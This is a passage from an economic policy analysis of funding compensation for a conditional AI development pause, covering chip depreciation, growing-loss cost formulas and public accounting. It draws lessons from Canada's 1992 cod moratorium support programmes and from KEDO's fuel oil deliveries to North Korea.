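Idle chips are the clearest example. They would have lost value even without a pause, because each new generation does the same work for less money. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of new AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023 (90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent). If the income from an old chip fell in line with the cost of replacing its performance, it would drop by about a third each year, which makes d about 0.4. An initial loss of $10 billion a year would then have an expected cost of $15.9 billion when λ is 0.2. If the pause never ended, the cost would be $23.3 billion.

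The unknown length of the pause matters much less for chips already bought than for a loss that stays the same each year. Most of the loss on the chips comes in the first few years, and the total cannot exceed what they could have earned.

The value of d is harder to settle. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports second-hand prices for two older Nvidia chips. The V100 cost $10,000 at its launch in 2018 and $60 by March 2026. The A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. These are average declines of about 48 and 27 percent a year, but in the paper's fitted curves, chips lose value slowly at first and faster as they age. The price data begin only three or four years after launch, when data centres start to discard the chips, so the early part of each curve is an extrapolation.

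In their accounts, large cloud companies spread the cost of their AI hardware evenly over five or six years, while an estimate in Fortune (2026) puts its economic life at about three. The investor Michael Burry has calculated that the industry could understate the hardware's loss of value by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) contrasts that figure with evidence that rents for some older chips have been rising.

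Recent rents count against the pessimistic view of how long AI chips stay valuable. In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argued that rents did not support the long lives the industry assumes for its chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By November, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), H100 rents had risen nearly 60 percent in a year, possibly because credit was tight. Some A100s are now rented into 2029, nine years after the chip came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

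Rents like these come from a shortage, and Duprey notes that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, could ease it. A funder should expect d to be low or negative during a shortage and high afterwards. Basing a long schedule of payments on either year's rents would be unwise.

The contract must also specify which kind of value it protects. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes what a company paid for a chip, what the chip will earn inside the business, what a buyer would pay for it today, and what replacing its computing power would cost. These can differ widely. The price a buyer would pay depends on the pause, so the parties would need a valuation from before anyone expected one.

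Some chip owners might even gain. If they could keep running existing AI models, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, and the pause stopped the supply of better chips, their old chips would face less competition and might rent for more.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that a version of an AI model loses value because rivals release better ones. Developers typically announce a version's retirement after eleven months, when it retains a fortieth of its peak share. A pause that bound every developer would stop those releases, so a laboratory could keep earning from a model it would otherwise have retired. A fund that compensated the laboratory for the models it could not build would pay too much unless it deducted this extra income.

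### Losses that grow

The loss of benefits from better AI, by contrast, may grow each year as the gap widens between the world with a pause and the world without one. If the loss grows at rate g, the expected cost is C/(r + λ − g).

With λ at 0.2, 10 percent annual growth in the loss raises the expected cost from $43.5 billion to $76.9 billion. At 25 percent the formula no longer works, because g exceeds r + λ and the expected cost has no upper limit. After 20 years at that rate, the loss would be about $1.5 trillion a year. The chance that the pause lasts that long is 1.8 percent, but 1.8 percent of $1.5 trillion is $27 billion, which is worth about $15 billion today. The twentieth year therefore adds more to the expected cost than the first, and each later year adds more still.

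The loss cannot grow at 25 percent for ever, because within 40 years it would be larger than the world's present output. The expected cost therefore depends on when the growth stops, which is also unknown. It would be $164 billion if the loss levelled off after ten years and $311 billion if it levelled off after twenty.

Recent growth in AI has been much faster than 25 percent a year. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that American spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, which is more than 140 percent a year. For a loss that kept growing at that pace, the expected cost would be finite only if the pause lasted less than about 14 months on average. That growth rate is a poor guide to g, because spending on compute is a cost rather than a benefit and growth this fast cannot continue for long. Still, a recipient could cite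 it to argue for a high g, and no one could check the claim because no one could observe what would have happened without the pause.

Uncertainty about the ending rate makes the problem worse. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) describes Weitzman's result that someone unsure which of several discount rates is right should value the very distant future using the lowest. For a fund, the lowest plausible ending rate therefore limits how fast the yearly payment can grow. In the two-case example the limit is 8 percent, the discount rate plus the slow ending rate of 0.05. If the payment grows at 5 percent, the expected cost is $177 billion. If it grows at 10 percent, the expected cost is unbounded, although that growth was affordable when λ was known to be 0.2. If the ending rate could be arbitrarily close to zero, as in Sozou's formula, the expected cost would be unbounded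 even if the payment grew only at the discount rate.

Funders have one good answer to large claims of this kind, which is that the benefits would not have been certain without a pause, because the AI systems that produced them might also have caused a catastrophe. The yearly chance of such a catastrophe belongs in the denominator with r and λ, since it too would have ended the benefits. If that chance were 5 percent, a loss growing at 25 percent a year with λ at 0.2 would have an expected cost of $333 billion rather than an unlimited one. But this is still nearly eight times the cost of a level loss, and a recipient that doubted the danger would reject the deduction.

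It may therefore be impossible for any funder to keep a promise of full compensation for as long as the pause lasts. Recipients would have good reason to doubt even a sincere promise, because the funder would be least able to pay when they needed the most money. To make the promise credible, the contract has to limit how fast payments grow, how many years they run or how much they total. It could still cover the full value of idle chips, because that value is bounded.

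### How public accounts would record the promise

Governments already make promises of uncertain cost. When a state guarantees a loan, for example, it pays only if the borrower defaults. Accountants call such a promise a contingent liability. Compensation under a treaty that might trigger a pause would also be a contingent liability. Once a pause had begun, the payments would be certain and only how long they would last would be unknown, so accountants would be more likely to treat the debt as a provision, a liability of uncertain timing or amount. Guarantees are still a useful comparison because governments have long underestimated their cost.

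The International Monetary Fund reported in a note on guarantees (IMF 2017) that contingent liabilities that fell due between 1990 and 2014 cost governments about 6 percent of GDP on average, and 57 percent in the worst case. Part of the problem is political, since guarantees do not usually get the same budget scrutiny as regular spending, as another IMF paper explains. An OECD paper recommends that governments treat guarantees, loans and direct spending consistently, so that ministers choose between them based on their expected effects.

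Under guidance from IPSASB (2023), the board that sets international accounting standards for the public sector, a government that gives a guarantee measures the expected loss and discloses the maximum it could have to pay. For an open-ended compensation promise, the government can record the expected cost once the parties have agreed on assumptions. In the two-case example, that cost is $71.9 billion. But the government has no maximum to disclose unless the contract contains a cap.

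The expected figure could also rise while the government was making payments, whereas an ordinary debt shrinks as the government pays it off. In the two-case example, the government would pay $50 billion over five years and then have to report that it owed $115 billion, $43 billion more than at the start, even though it had made no new promises. Opponents of the payments could present the increase as mismanagement even if the original estimate had been sound.

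A government could record only the $10 billion due each year. The open-ended promise would then look far cheaper than a buyout at $71.9 billion, although the two have the same expected cost, and ministers who wanted a small number in this year's budget would choose the promise. The IMF's *Fiscal Transparency Code* (2014) discourages this for guarantees by asking governments to disclose their exposure regularly and have it authorised by law. If a legislature applied the same rule to a compensation fund, it would have to vote on the long-run exposure before the first payment, and members would presumably ask for a cap.

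## Canada's cod fishing moratorium, planned for two years and lifted after thirty-two

On 2 July 1992 the Canadian government banned fishing for northern cod, the stock off eastern Newfoundland and southern Labrador, and promised to support the people who lost their work. Ministers expected the fish to recover within two years, but the moratorium lasted thirty-two, and the main income support ran out after six. This is probably the closest precedent for a conditional AI pause with a compensation fund, because the government tied the ban to a condition without knowing when it would be met, and then had to keep finding money for support.

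### A date without a forecast behind it

John Crosbie, the fisheries minister, said fishing would resume in the spring of 1994. He acknowledged a "moral obligation" to fishers and plant workers who had lost their income through no fault of their own. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992), only a two-year halt could quickly restore the spawning biomass (the total weight of fish old enough to breed) to its long-term average. The biomass had fallen by three quarters since 1990.

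The two-year term had some biological basis. Northern cod start breeding at about age seven, and most of the survivors that would soon form the breeding stock were five or six, so they would be old enough by 1994. But the government's scientific advisers could not say whether the unusually high death rate of 1991 would continue through 1992, and they did not project catches beyond that year. Fisheries and Oceans Canada published this caveat with the announcement of the moratorium.

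Ministers also wanted two years so that officials and the industry could plan a self-sustaining fishery, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A Recent Account of Canada’s Atlantic Cod Fishery*. The two years were therefore partly a planning period, but most people took them as a forecast. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans later recalled that in 1992 it was widely accepted that fishing could resume by the 1994 season.

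The first payments were $225 a week for ten weeks (all sums in the cod case are in Canadian dollars). They went to about 19,000 people who had used up their unemployment insurance or did not qualify for it. Two weeks later the government raised the payments and announced a two-year programme, the Northern Cod Adjustment and Recovery Program (NCARP), which also paid for training, early retirement and the surrender of fishing licences. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador counted about 28,000 eligible people. The average cheque was $300 a week by early 1994, according to a chronology from Memorial University. If everyone eligible had drawn that amount, NCARP's income support alone would have cost about $440 million a year.

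Fisheries and Oceans Canada puts all federal aid to the Atlantic fishing industry between 1992 and 2001 at $3.9 billion. Subtracting the budgets of the later programmes leaves roughly $1.1 billion for NCARP and some smaller schemes.

In June 1993, within the moratorium's first year, scientists reported that the stock was still shrinking and that they expected no significant recovery before the late 1990s, well after the planned reopening in 1994. The government closed several other cod fisheries that August. On 20 December a new fisheries minister, Brian Tobin, extended the moratorium indefinitely from the start of 1994. By January 1995, surveys suggested that the northern cod had virtually disappeared, and in 1998 another minister said that the stocks might take decades to rebuild. The expected wait grew as the moratorium went on, as in the example of the fast and slow pauses.

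### How a five-year fund ran short

NCARP was due to end on 15 May 1994, so Tobin's announcement left less than five months to design a successor. The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS) began on 16 May with $1.9 billion for five years. It covered people in five provinces who had depended on cod or other groundfish, which live near the seabed. Ministers also wanted it to shrink the industry, so they set a goal of halving the capacity to catch and process groundfish. Recipients got $211 to $382 a week, at rates 6 percent lower than before. At first, they had to take part in counselling, training or community work in return.

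Human Resources Development Canada's *TAGS/HRDC Program Description* gives the original budget. The department, which ran most of the programme, had $689 million for income support and $747 million for training and other measures to get people into new work. The fisheries department had another $277 million, mainly to buy out licences.

The income support budget came to about $23,000 for each of the 30,000 expected recipients. At the planned average of $270 to $285 a week, that would cover only 80 to 85 weeks out of five years. Unemployment insurance would cover some of the other weeks, and many people would qualify for less than the full term. But the forecasters also counted on 10 percent of recipients dropping out each year, and expected only 8,500 to remain by 1999.

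About 52,000 people applied and 40,025 qualified. (The House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans gives the original forecast as 26,500, which would make the error about a half instead of a third.) The number of recipients exceeded the forecast by 21 percent in Newfoundland and by 73 percent in the other four provinces together. Officials had based the forecast on the earlier programmes, and they knew much less about places where no moratorium had applied before.

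Nobody had figures on how much of a worker's income came from groundfish, so officials judged eligibility by workplace. Someone laid off by a plant could qualify if groundfish made up at least 25 percent of what the plant processed, even if they had handled other species. The fisheries department had estimated 31,000 potential recipients from lists of employees at a given time. Human Resources Development Canada estimated 39,000 by counting everyone who had worked in the sector and paid unemployment insurance contributions. The higher estimate was nearly right, but the government budgeted for a number close to the lower one.

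Recipients also stayed much longer than the forecasters had assumed. By March 1997 only 0.5 percent had dropped out. Officials had expected licence buyouts and other cuts in capacity to remove 5,400 people from the rolls. The buyouts did not start until October 1995, and by August 1996 they had removed 478 licence holders, while 333 fishers and crew members had taken early retirement. Provincial governments were reluctant to name the fish plants that should close.

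The government responded by moving money out of retraining. In February 1995 it dropped the requirement that everyone take part in training or similar activities and halved the budget for these activities. By that autumn the department had changed its spending plans as follows.

| Item in the TAGS budget | Original plan, 1994 ($ million) | Estimate, autumn 1995 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Income support | 689 | 1,300 |
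| Training and other job measures | 747 | 285 |
| Administration | 80 | 66 |

Ministers found it hard to cut income support payments. In August 1995 they announced that recipients would go without benefits for two weeks each year, but twelve days later they withdrew the plan and spread a reduction over twenty weeks instead, according to Memorial University. That October they covered another shortfall with money from job measures and administration instead of changing the income support as earlier proposed, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador.

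These cuts were not enough. In July 1996 officials estimated that income support would cost $900 million from April of that year to May 1999, and they had $400 million left for it. They closed $330 million of the gap by cutting administration, ending new training and job measures, and moving most of the remaining licence money to income support. To save the other $170 million, they ended TAGS payments in August 1998, nine months early.

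Ending TAGS early saved almost nothing. In June 1998 the government announced a $730 million follow-up package, the Canadian Fisheries Adjustment and Recovery Plan. It included $180 million in lump sums to replace what recipients would have received in the fifth year of TAGS, slightly more than the early end was supposed to save. Another $250 million went to licence buyouts, which the government had cut back under TAGS. The rest was $135 million for training and income adjustment, up to $100 million for regional development and up to $65 million for early retirement.

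### Miscounting and the unknown duration

Officials underestimated the number of TAGS recipients, but the program would have run short of money even if they had predicted it correctly. The autumn 1995 estimate for income support was $611 million above the original budget. At the planned cost per recipient, the additional recipients would have added about $230 million, or 38 percent of that overrun. The expected cost per recipient also rose, from about $23,000 to $32,500, probably in large part because people were staying in the program longer. That increase would have added about $285 million, or 47 percent, even with the planned number of recipients. The rest of the overrun comes from the two errors together, since the additional recipients also cost more than planned.

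The length of the moratorium did not directly add to this overrun, because TAGS was due to end in 1999 whether or not the cod had recovered. The program therefore cost no more than it would have if the closure had lasted seven years instead of thirty-two.

But the unknown duration helped cause the miscount. Ministers had planned for two years, and when the fish did not return, they had to replace NCARP in a hurry. They started TAGS before they had settled which fishers would have a place in the future industry or agreed with the provinces on closing plants. Human Resources Development Canada defended the haste, saying that people who had lost their livelihood needed the money urgently. That is a fair defence of the 1994 decision, but less so of the 1992 planning, when the government's own advisers could not forecast the next year.

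The unknown duration also made it hard to judge what a buyout was worth. In Newfoundland the government paid $19.3 million for 177 groundfish licences in 1995 and $25.9 million for 213 in 1996, averaging about $109,000 and $122,000 per licence. Officials estimated that keeping someone on TAGS for its full five years cost $80,000. A buyout therefore cost as much as roughly seven years of support, so it was good value only if the cod took longer than that to come back and the government would otherwise have kept supporting fishers until they did.

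### Whether people left the fishery

Human Resources Development Canada hired consultants to find out whether TAGS recipients were moving into other work. They counted people as having left the groundfish industry if they earned at least 80 percent of their former income from other sources and relied no more than before on unemployment insurance. The department's *Evaluation of The Atlantic Groundfish Strategy (TAGS)* (1998) reports that 10,635 people met this test in 1996, about 1,500 more had retired, and about 28,000 had not left.

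Of the 10,635 who had left groundfish, all but 1,040 caught or processed other species, and the great majority of them were ready to return if groundfish reopened. Fewer than 3 percent of all recipients had found their main work outside the industry.

The payments gave people little financial reason to leave the fishery. Recipients' median income in 1995 was $14,721, almost the same as the $14,668 they had earned in a typical year before the closures. Many programme managers thought that the amount or the length of the benefits discouraged people from leaving. Workers also feared losing their licence or their seniority at the plant if they took another job, and some plant owners avoided telling them how poor their prospects were because they wanted to keep their workforce. Drawing the benefit and waiting was sensible for someone who believed that the cod might return in a few years.

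The evidence is less clear on how much of the waiting the benefits caused. Recipients were less likely to have a job than similar people outside the programme, but the consultants had trouble finding a good comparison group in similar places. Half of the recipients were 40 or older, 72 percent had not finished high school, and many lived in remote villages with high unemployment. People with longer eligibility were more likely to have left groundfish. Of those whose benefits ran to 1998 or 1999, 30 percent had left, compared with 11 percent of those whose benefits ended in 1996. Longer support may not have caused this difference, because the people who received the full term included established boat owners, who could switch to other species more easily.

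The consultants had planned a closer study of how income support affected people's choices, which is the most useful question for later funds. The department cancelled the study when it cut the programme, so the question has no good answer.

Not every recipient depended on the money. A shellfish boom made the province's catch worth more in 1995 than in any year leading up to the moratorium, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, and several thousand people needed little or nothing from TAGS. Only 28 percent of participants had no other income in 1996, the provincial government reports in its highlights of the same review. The consultants thought about 40 percent of the fishers on TAGS might not have needed it, because they had successful businesses in other species.

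Some of the cost moved to other public budgets as TAGS ended. Of the people in the province who stopped collecting benefits between December 1994 and May 1996, 23 percent later received social assistance. New claims for fishers' unemployment insurance fell from 11,960 in 1991 to 6,430 in 1994, while many fishers were on TAGS, then rose to 12,290 by 2004, according to *Employment Insurance*, a review of trends in Newfoundland and Labrador.

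The goal of a smaller industry was partly met. After four programmes, the number of groundfish licence holders in Atlantic Canada had fallen by about 40 percent, from 17,200 in 1992 to 10,372 in 2002.

### What the changing dates did to trust

The consultants were carrying out their second survey of recipients when the minister announced the cuts of July 1996. More people then refused to be interviewed, and those who agreed talked for much longer and tended to answer every question negatively. The consultants and Human Resources Development Canada stopped the survey because they could no longer use it to measure anything except the reaction to the cuts. In their final evaluation, the consultants concluded that the frequent changes to TAGS, along with reforms to unemployment insurance and fishing licences, had added to anger and distrust of the government. They also thought the uncertainty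 had made people less willing to risk changing jobs.

The budget figures don't show how changes to the support disrupted people's plans. The government wanted people to plan a life outside the fishery, but it kept changing when their support would end and what training they could get. In a February 1998 speech recorded by openparliament.ca, an opposition member of Parliament complained that promised income was "suddenly being pulled" from people who had made plans around it.

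Members of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans visited fifteen communities in late 1997 to hear from those affected. In almost every one, witnesses said nobody from Parliament or the senior civil service had come to listen to them before. Many were grateful for the visit but doubted the committee could change much.

Announcements that support was ending for good were not reliable either. When the government launched the 1998 package, the fisheries minister called it the last chance to leave the cod fishery with public help. But the government offered more support when it closed the fishery again in April 2003 after a limited reopening. It offered $50 million for affected communities and research, followed by $27 million in temporary income support. These sums were small and did not pay for another round of licence buyouts.

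### Reopening under a revised limit

The moratorium was never a complete ban for long. The government allowed a small inshore fishery from 1998 to 2002, closed it in 2003, and opened what it called a stewardship fishery in 2006. By 2023, inshore boats in that fishery were catching about 13,000 tonnes a year. If a contract had promised payments "until the moratorium ends", they could have stopped in 1998, 2006 or 2024, depending on how the contract defined the end.

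On 26 June 2024 the Government of Canada (2024) announced that the moratorium was over and set a commercial catch limit of 18,000 tonnes. The test for recovery was the limit reference point, the spawning biomass below which a stock is in the "critical zone" and at risk of serious harm. In 2010 scientists had set this limit at the average spawning biomass of the 1980s. In October 2023, using a new model with data going back to 1954, they changed it to 40 percent of the biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch.

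Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) reports that the old limit was roughly 40 percent higher than the new one, while the estimates of the stock since 1983 had hardly changed. Under the new limit, the cod had been out of the critical zone since 2016. The stock in 2024 was about 24 percent above the new limit but would still have been below the old one. It had not grown for eight years, so its status changed because scientists had revised the limit.

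The scientists changed the limit because almost three decades of older data gave them a better view of what the stock could support. But the case for reopening was weak even under the new limit. They estimated a 22 percent chance that the stock was still in the critical zone, and found that it was more likely to shrink than to grow by 2027 at every level of fishing they examined, including none.

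Officials advised the minister, Diane Lebouthillier, to keep the stewardship fishery at 13,000 tonnes. She instead chose the largest of three options, which also readmitted the bigger offshore boats, according to the fishers' union FFAW-Unifor in *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024). Her political advisers had argued that reopening would be "politically a victory", according to National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*. Noel Cadigan, a former government cod scientist, told CBC that the decision had baffled him (excerpted in Saving Seafood, 2024). The environmental group Oceana Canada said it was premature to celebrate a recovery.

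In the minister's defence, the extra fishing added little to the risk. The 2024 assessment put the chance of the stock being in the critical zone by 2027 at 42 percent with no fishing, 47 percent at the existing catch and 49 percent if the catch rose by half. Most cod deaths were from natural causes, largely a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat.

The union went to court to stop the reopening, although its members had lived under the moratorium for three decades. It objected that the government had promised the first 115,000 tonnes of any recovered fishery to inshore boats and Indigenous groups. In October 2024, a federal court refused to halt the fishery, according to Memorial University's *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery*. People who adapt to a restriction may gain a stake in how it ends, and even in keeping it.

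The cod then did better than the scientists had expected. The estimated spawning biomass grew from about 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026 (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026*, 2026). The government raised the catch limit to 38,000 tonnes in 2025. In June 2026 it raised the limit to 59,000 tonnes and declared the stock healthy for the first time since the moratorium began (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). The fishery's peak catch, in 1968, was 810,000 tonnes.

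The stock has improved, but part of its new status again comes from a change in the threshold. The stock counts as healthy at twice the limit reference point, and that limit fell by about 14 percent between the 2024 and 2026 assessments. Measured against the 2024 limit, the 2026 stock would be just short of healthy. The scientists warn that the stock's status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the growth in fish justifies.

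Such revisions would have shortened or extended payments from a compensation fund with a similar exit test by years. If the 2023 method had been in use from the start, the cod stock would have met the test in 2016. The parties to an AI pause would need to agree in advance who may revise the exit criteria and whether a revision also changes what the funders owe.

### Workers in one country and states under a pause

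In Canada, a single government imposed the moratorium, paid the compensation, decided who qualified and judged when the fish had recovered. The recipients could protest or sue, but they could not leave the arrangement, and the moratorium continued after TAGS ran out of money. States, by contrast, can refuse to join an AI pause, and some could break it in secret. If funders stopped paying them, the pause might therefore end too, unless the treaty penalized leaving as heavily as the draft by Scher and colleagues would.

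Negotiators would be unlikely to miscount people in the same way, because they know how many states there are, but they could easily make a similar mistake about losses. TAGS paid workers whose plants were only partly connected to groundfish, because nobody had the records to distinguish them. A government could similarly blame the pause for a general slump in its technology industry, and funders would struggle to disprove this.

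An AI pause also differs from the cod moratorium in what would end it. Money could not make cod breed faster, and a worker on TAGS could not delay the stock's recovery. The exit criteria of an AI pause depend largely on research, so funders could try to shorten the pause by paying for more research, and a recipient with a vote on the criteria could prolong it. Experts still disagreed about whether the cod had recovered after survey ships had counted them for decades, and safety research has no measure as well established as a fish count.

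Canadian ministers had a political reason to protect TAGS income support. About 70 percent of recipients lived in Newfoundland and Labrador, where they and their families could vote. Ministers cut retraining several times before they shortened the income support, and then they paid for the missing months anyway. Citizens of a state that receives compensation have no vote in the countries that fund it, so if the fund ran short of money, it might cut their payments before other spending.

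## Fuel oil for North Korea until a reactor was finished

In October 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil every year until a new nuclear power reactor was ready. In return, North Korea froze the programme that could have given it plutonium for nuclear weapons. The oil came for almost eight years, often late, and stopped when the reactor was still years from completion. Unlike the cod payments, this was a deal between states, and North Korea could end the freeze itself if the oil stopped.

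### A promise in tons with no end date

Under the agreement, known as the Agreed Framework, North Korea shut down a small reactor, halted work on two larger ones and closed a plant that could extract plutonium from used fuel. In return, it was to receive two light-water reactors, a type whose used fuel is harder to turn into bomb material. Until the first was complete, it would get heavy fuel oil, a thick residue that power stations can burn. It would receive 150,000 tons in the first year and 500,000 tons in each later year. The first reactor was due to be finished in 2003.

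The United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to carry out these promises. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for almost all of the reactors, at an estimated $4.6 billion, and expected the United States to provide the oil.

Five years after the signing, the parties still had no agreed schedule for building the reactors, so GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, could not give an end date for the oil deliveries. That date also depended on inspections, because KEDO would not deliver the main nuclear components until North Korea had satisfied international inspectors.

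The price per ton was just as uncertain. Including freight, KEDO paid more than $136 a ton in October 1996, less than $86 in February 1999 and $123 that August. In 2001 it paid an average of $162, according to KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002).

The total cost depended on both the price of oil and the time needed to finish the reactor, so the two uncertainties multiplied each other. In early 1999, a funder could have budgeted about $240 million by assuming that the oil would cost $49 million a year, as it had in 1998, for the five years to the end of 2003. If the reactor had taken until the end of 2008 and oil had stayed at its 2001 price, the bill would have been about $810 million.

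The funders promised North Korea a fixed tonnage of oil, so they bore the whole risk of rising prices, even though their legislatures budgeted in money. At the 2001 price, the budget that bought 500,000 tons for 1998 would have bought only 300,000. A compensation fund for an AI pause would take on a similar risk if it promised computing time instead of cash, because the price of renting chips can rise sharply.

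### Who paid, and what KEDO owed

In 1995 the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told Congress that he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year and other countries to provide the rest. The oil for 1996 cost $67 million, so the other countries would have had to provide at least $37 million.

American diplomats asked 37 countries and the European Union for contributions. Kuwait refused several times, and most donors each gave less than $1 million in total. Rust Deming, a State Department official, conceded at a July 1998 hearing that the department had been "overly optimistic" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework*, 1998).

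The costs below come from GAO and KEDO, and the contributions come from *U.S. Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Jun 2003), a report for Congress.

| Year | Cost of the oil ($ million) | Contributions for oil ($ million) | US share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 15.8 | 12.2 | 45% |
| 1996 | 67.4 | 41.6 | 53% |
| 1997 | 65.0 | 40.1 | 52% |
| 1998 | 48.7 | 64.9 | 71% |
| 1999 | 25.5 (March to July) | 77.6 | 79% |
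| 2000 | 78.9 | 76.1 | 80% |
| 2001 | 92.0 | 89.9 | 78% |
| 2002 | – | 92.4 | 98% |

(The costs up to 1999 follow KEDO's delivery years, which did not match calendar years. The other figures are for calendar years.)

Over the first three years, the oil cost $148 million and governments contributed $94 million. KEDO borrowed from banks and its oil suppliers to cover most of the difference, and began 1998 $47 million in debt. Japan had provided $19 million that KEDO could use as security for loans but could not spend freely.

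Senator Craig Thomas, who chaired the hearing, said Congress had approved all the money the administration requested for oil. For 1998 that meant $38 million, plus $10 million on condition that other countries gave a similar amount. Deming said the department was struggling to meet it because almost all the foreign money had arrived before Congress set the condition.

For the next year the administration asked for only $35 million, although a year's oil cost $55 million to $65 million. Thomas suspected that Christopher's estimate had made officials reluctant to ask for more. When a legislature votes the money yearly, an optimistic first estimate can keep later requests too low, because officials must admit the mistake to request a realistic sum.

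The State Department moved money from other programmes to fill part of the gap, and the American contribution rose steeply from 1998. By the end of 2002 the United States had given $378 million for oil. At $30 million a year, the top of Christopher's range, eight years of contributions would have come to $240 million.

From 1998, Congress also attached conditions to the money. Manyin and Jun explain that the president had to certify progress in talks on both North Korea's missiles and its nuclear programme before releasing funds to KEDO. The freeze did not cover missiles, so North Korea could in principle have complied and still lost the oil.

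The EU's promise was longer but hardly firmer. In December 2001 the EU extended its KEDO membership by five years and announced that it intended to give up to 20 million euros a year. KEDO recorded only the first payment in its accounts, because the EU had not committed unconditionally to the others.

### Late oil and North Korea's complaints

KEDO delivered the 1996 oil by the October deadline, but it didn't finish the 1997 quota until January 1998 or the 1998 quota until February 1999. The Arms Control Association's *On Track in North Korea* blamed the delay in the 1997 quota on KEDO's lack of money and North Korea's poor facilities for unloading and storing oil.

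Shipments were also irregular. KEDO sent nothing in some months and 103,500 tons in October 1996, more than a fifth of a year's supply. By mid-1999 KEDO had paid about $3 million because tankers had to wait to unload, and another $4 million in interest. These charges made up only 3 percent of the $222 million spent on oil by then, so irregular funding added little to the bill.

It did more damage to relations with North Korea. In May 1998 the North Korean foreign ministry warned that the consequences would be "unpredictably serious" if the United States did not meet its obligations. Workers began maintenance at the plutonium plant. The agreement allowed this work, and inspectors supervised it. By July, KEDO had delivered 152,000 of the 500,000 tons due that year, and its director, Desaix Anderson, told the senators that it had no money for the rest.

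Deming insisted that the United States was still meeting its obligations because the full amount would arrive by the end of the calendar year. It arrived two months after the year ended. Senator John Kerry asked why the department would accept any delay when it was trying to build a relationship with such an isolated country.

North Korea wanted a schedule of delivery dates for future years as well as the current one. In February 1999 KEDO provided its first schedule, which covered about seven months. KEDO warned that the exact timing would depend on funding, which its members' legislatures had to approve.

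Cheaper oil and larger contributions made deliveries more regular for a time. Then prices rose again, and KEDO completed both its 2000 and 2001 quotas about four months late. At the end of 2001 it owed $34 million.

### Why the reactor fell behind

KEDO signed the main construction contract in December 1999 and started digging the foundations in September 2001. By then it clearly could not meet the 2003 target.

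All sides contributed to the delay. Joel Wit, who coordinated the Agreed Framework at the State Department, wrote in *The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization* (1999) that North Korea spent the first eight months resisting a South Korean reactor design. The funders took years to divide the cost. Nuclear Engineering International reported that under their 1998 formula, South Korea agreed to pay 70 percent and Japan's share would fall from 30 to 22 percent after two years, which left 8 percent still to be found from other countries.

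In April 2000 North Korea withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site in a dispute over their contract. The main contractor eventually brought in about 430 people from Uzbekistan and had to build more housing for them. KEDO also had to find a new turbine supplier, because the company that had supplied the South Korean model plant declined to take part.

Each year of delay obliged the funders to buy North Korea another 500,000 tons of oil. The United States paid for most of the oil, while South Korea and Japan paid for the construction, so the government that would save the most from a faster project was not the one financing it. North Korea received more oil the longer the work took, but it also had to wait longer for reactors worth far more. The agreement gave the parties different interests in when the payments would end, though there is no good evidence that anyone delayed on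 purpose.

### The end of the oil and the reactors

In October 2002 American officials reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which can also be used in nuclear weapons. In November KEDO's board decided to suspend the oil shipments starting in December. By the end of December North Korea had expelled the international inspectors. In January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and it soon restarted its reactor.

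The reactor project continued after the oil shipments ended. KEDO reduced the work to a minimum in what Brookings (2006) calls an "invisible slowdown", then suspended construction from December 2003. Governments provided about $355 million for the reactors in 2003 and $99 million in 2004 as the project wound down, according to *KEDO funding*, a dataset taken from the organisation's 2005 annual report. The last workers left in January 2006. That May the board ended the project and blamed North Korea for failing to take the steps it had agreed to, according to KEDO's chronology.

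### What the late oil, the uranium and American politics explain

Some evidence suggests that late deliveries weakened North Korea's commitment. When Anderson visited in November 1997, officials told him that some of their colleagues wanted to resume nuclear work because KEDO was moving too slowly. But the officials also complained about American sanctions and the pace of construction, and Deming thought they were looking for leverage.

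The timing does not fit this explanation well. The plutonium freeze held in 1998, when KEDO was short of money and far behind, and ended only after the oil stopped. Late oil also does not seem to have left power stations without fuel in 2001. According to KEDO's figures, which rely partly on North Korean reports, North Korea's stocks never fell below 198,000 tons that year, about five months' use.

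Late deliveries might still have persuaded North Korea that it needed another route to a bomb in case the Americans stopped paying. But Deming told the senators that American officials had no real insight into how North Korea's leaders made decisions.

The uranium programme best explains why the oil stopped when it did. The Agreed Framework dealt mainly with plutonium, but it committed North Korea to an earlier declaration between the two Koreas that banned uranium enrichment. Manyin and Jun therefore judge that the programme violated the spirit of the agreement and arguably its letter. Wit had listed enrichment among the banned activities in 1999, so this reading predates both the Bush administration and the discovery of the programme.

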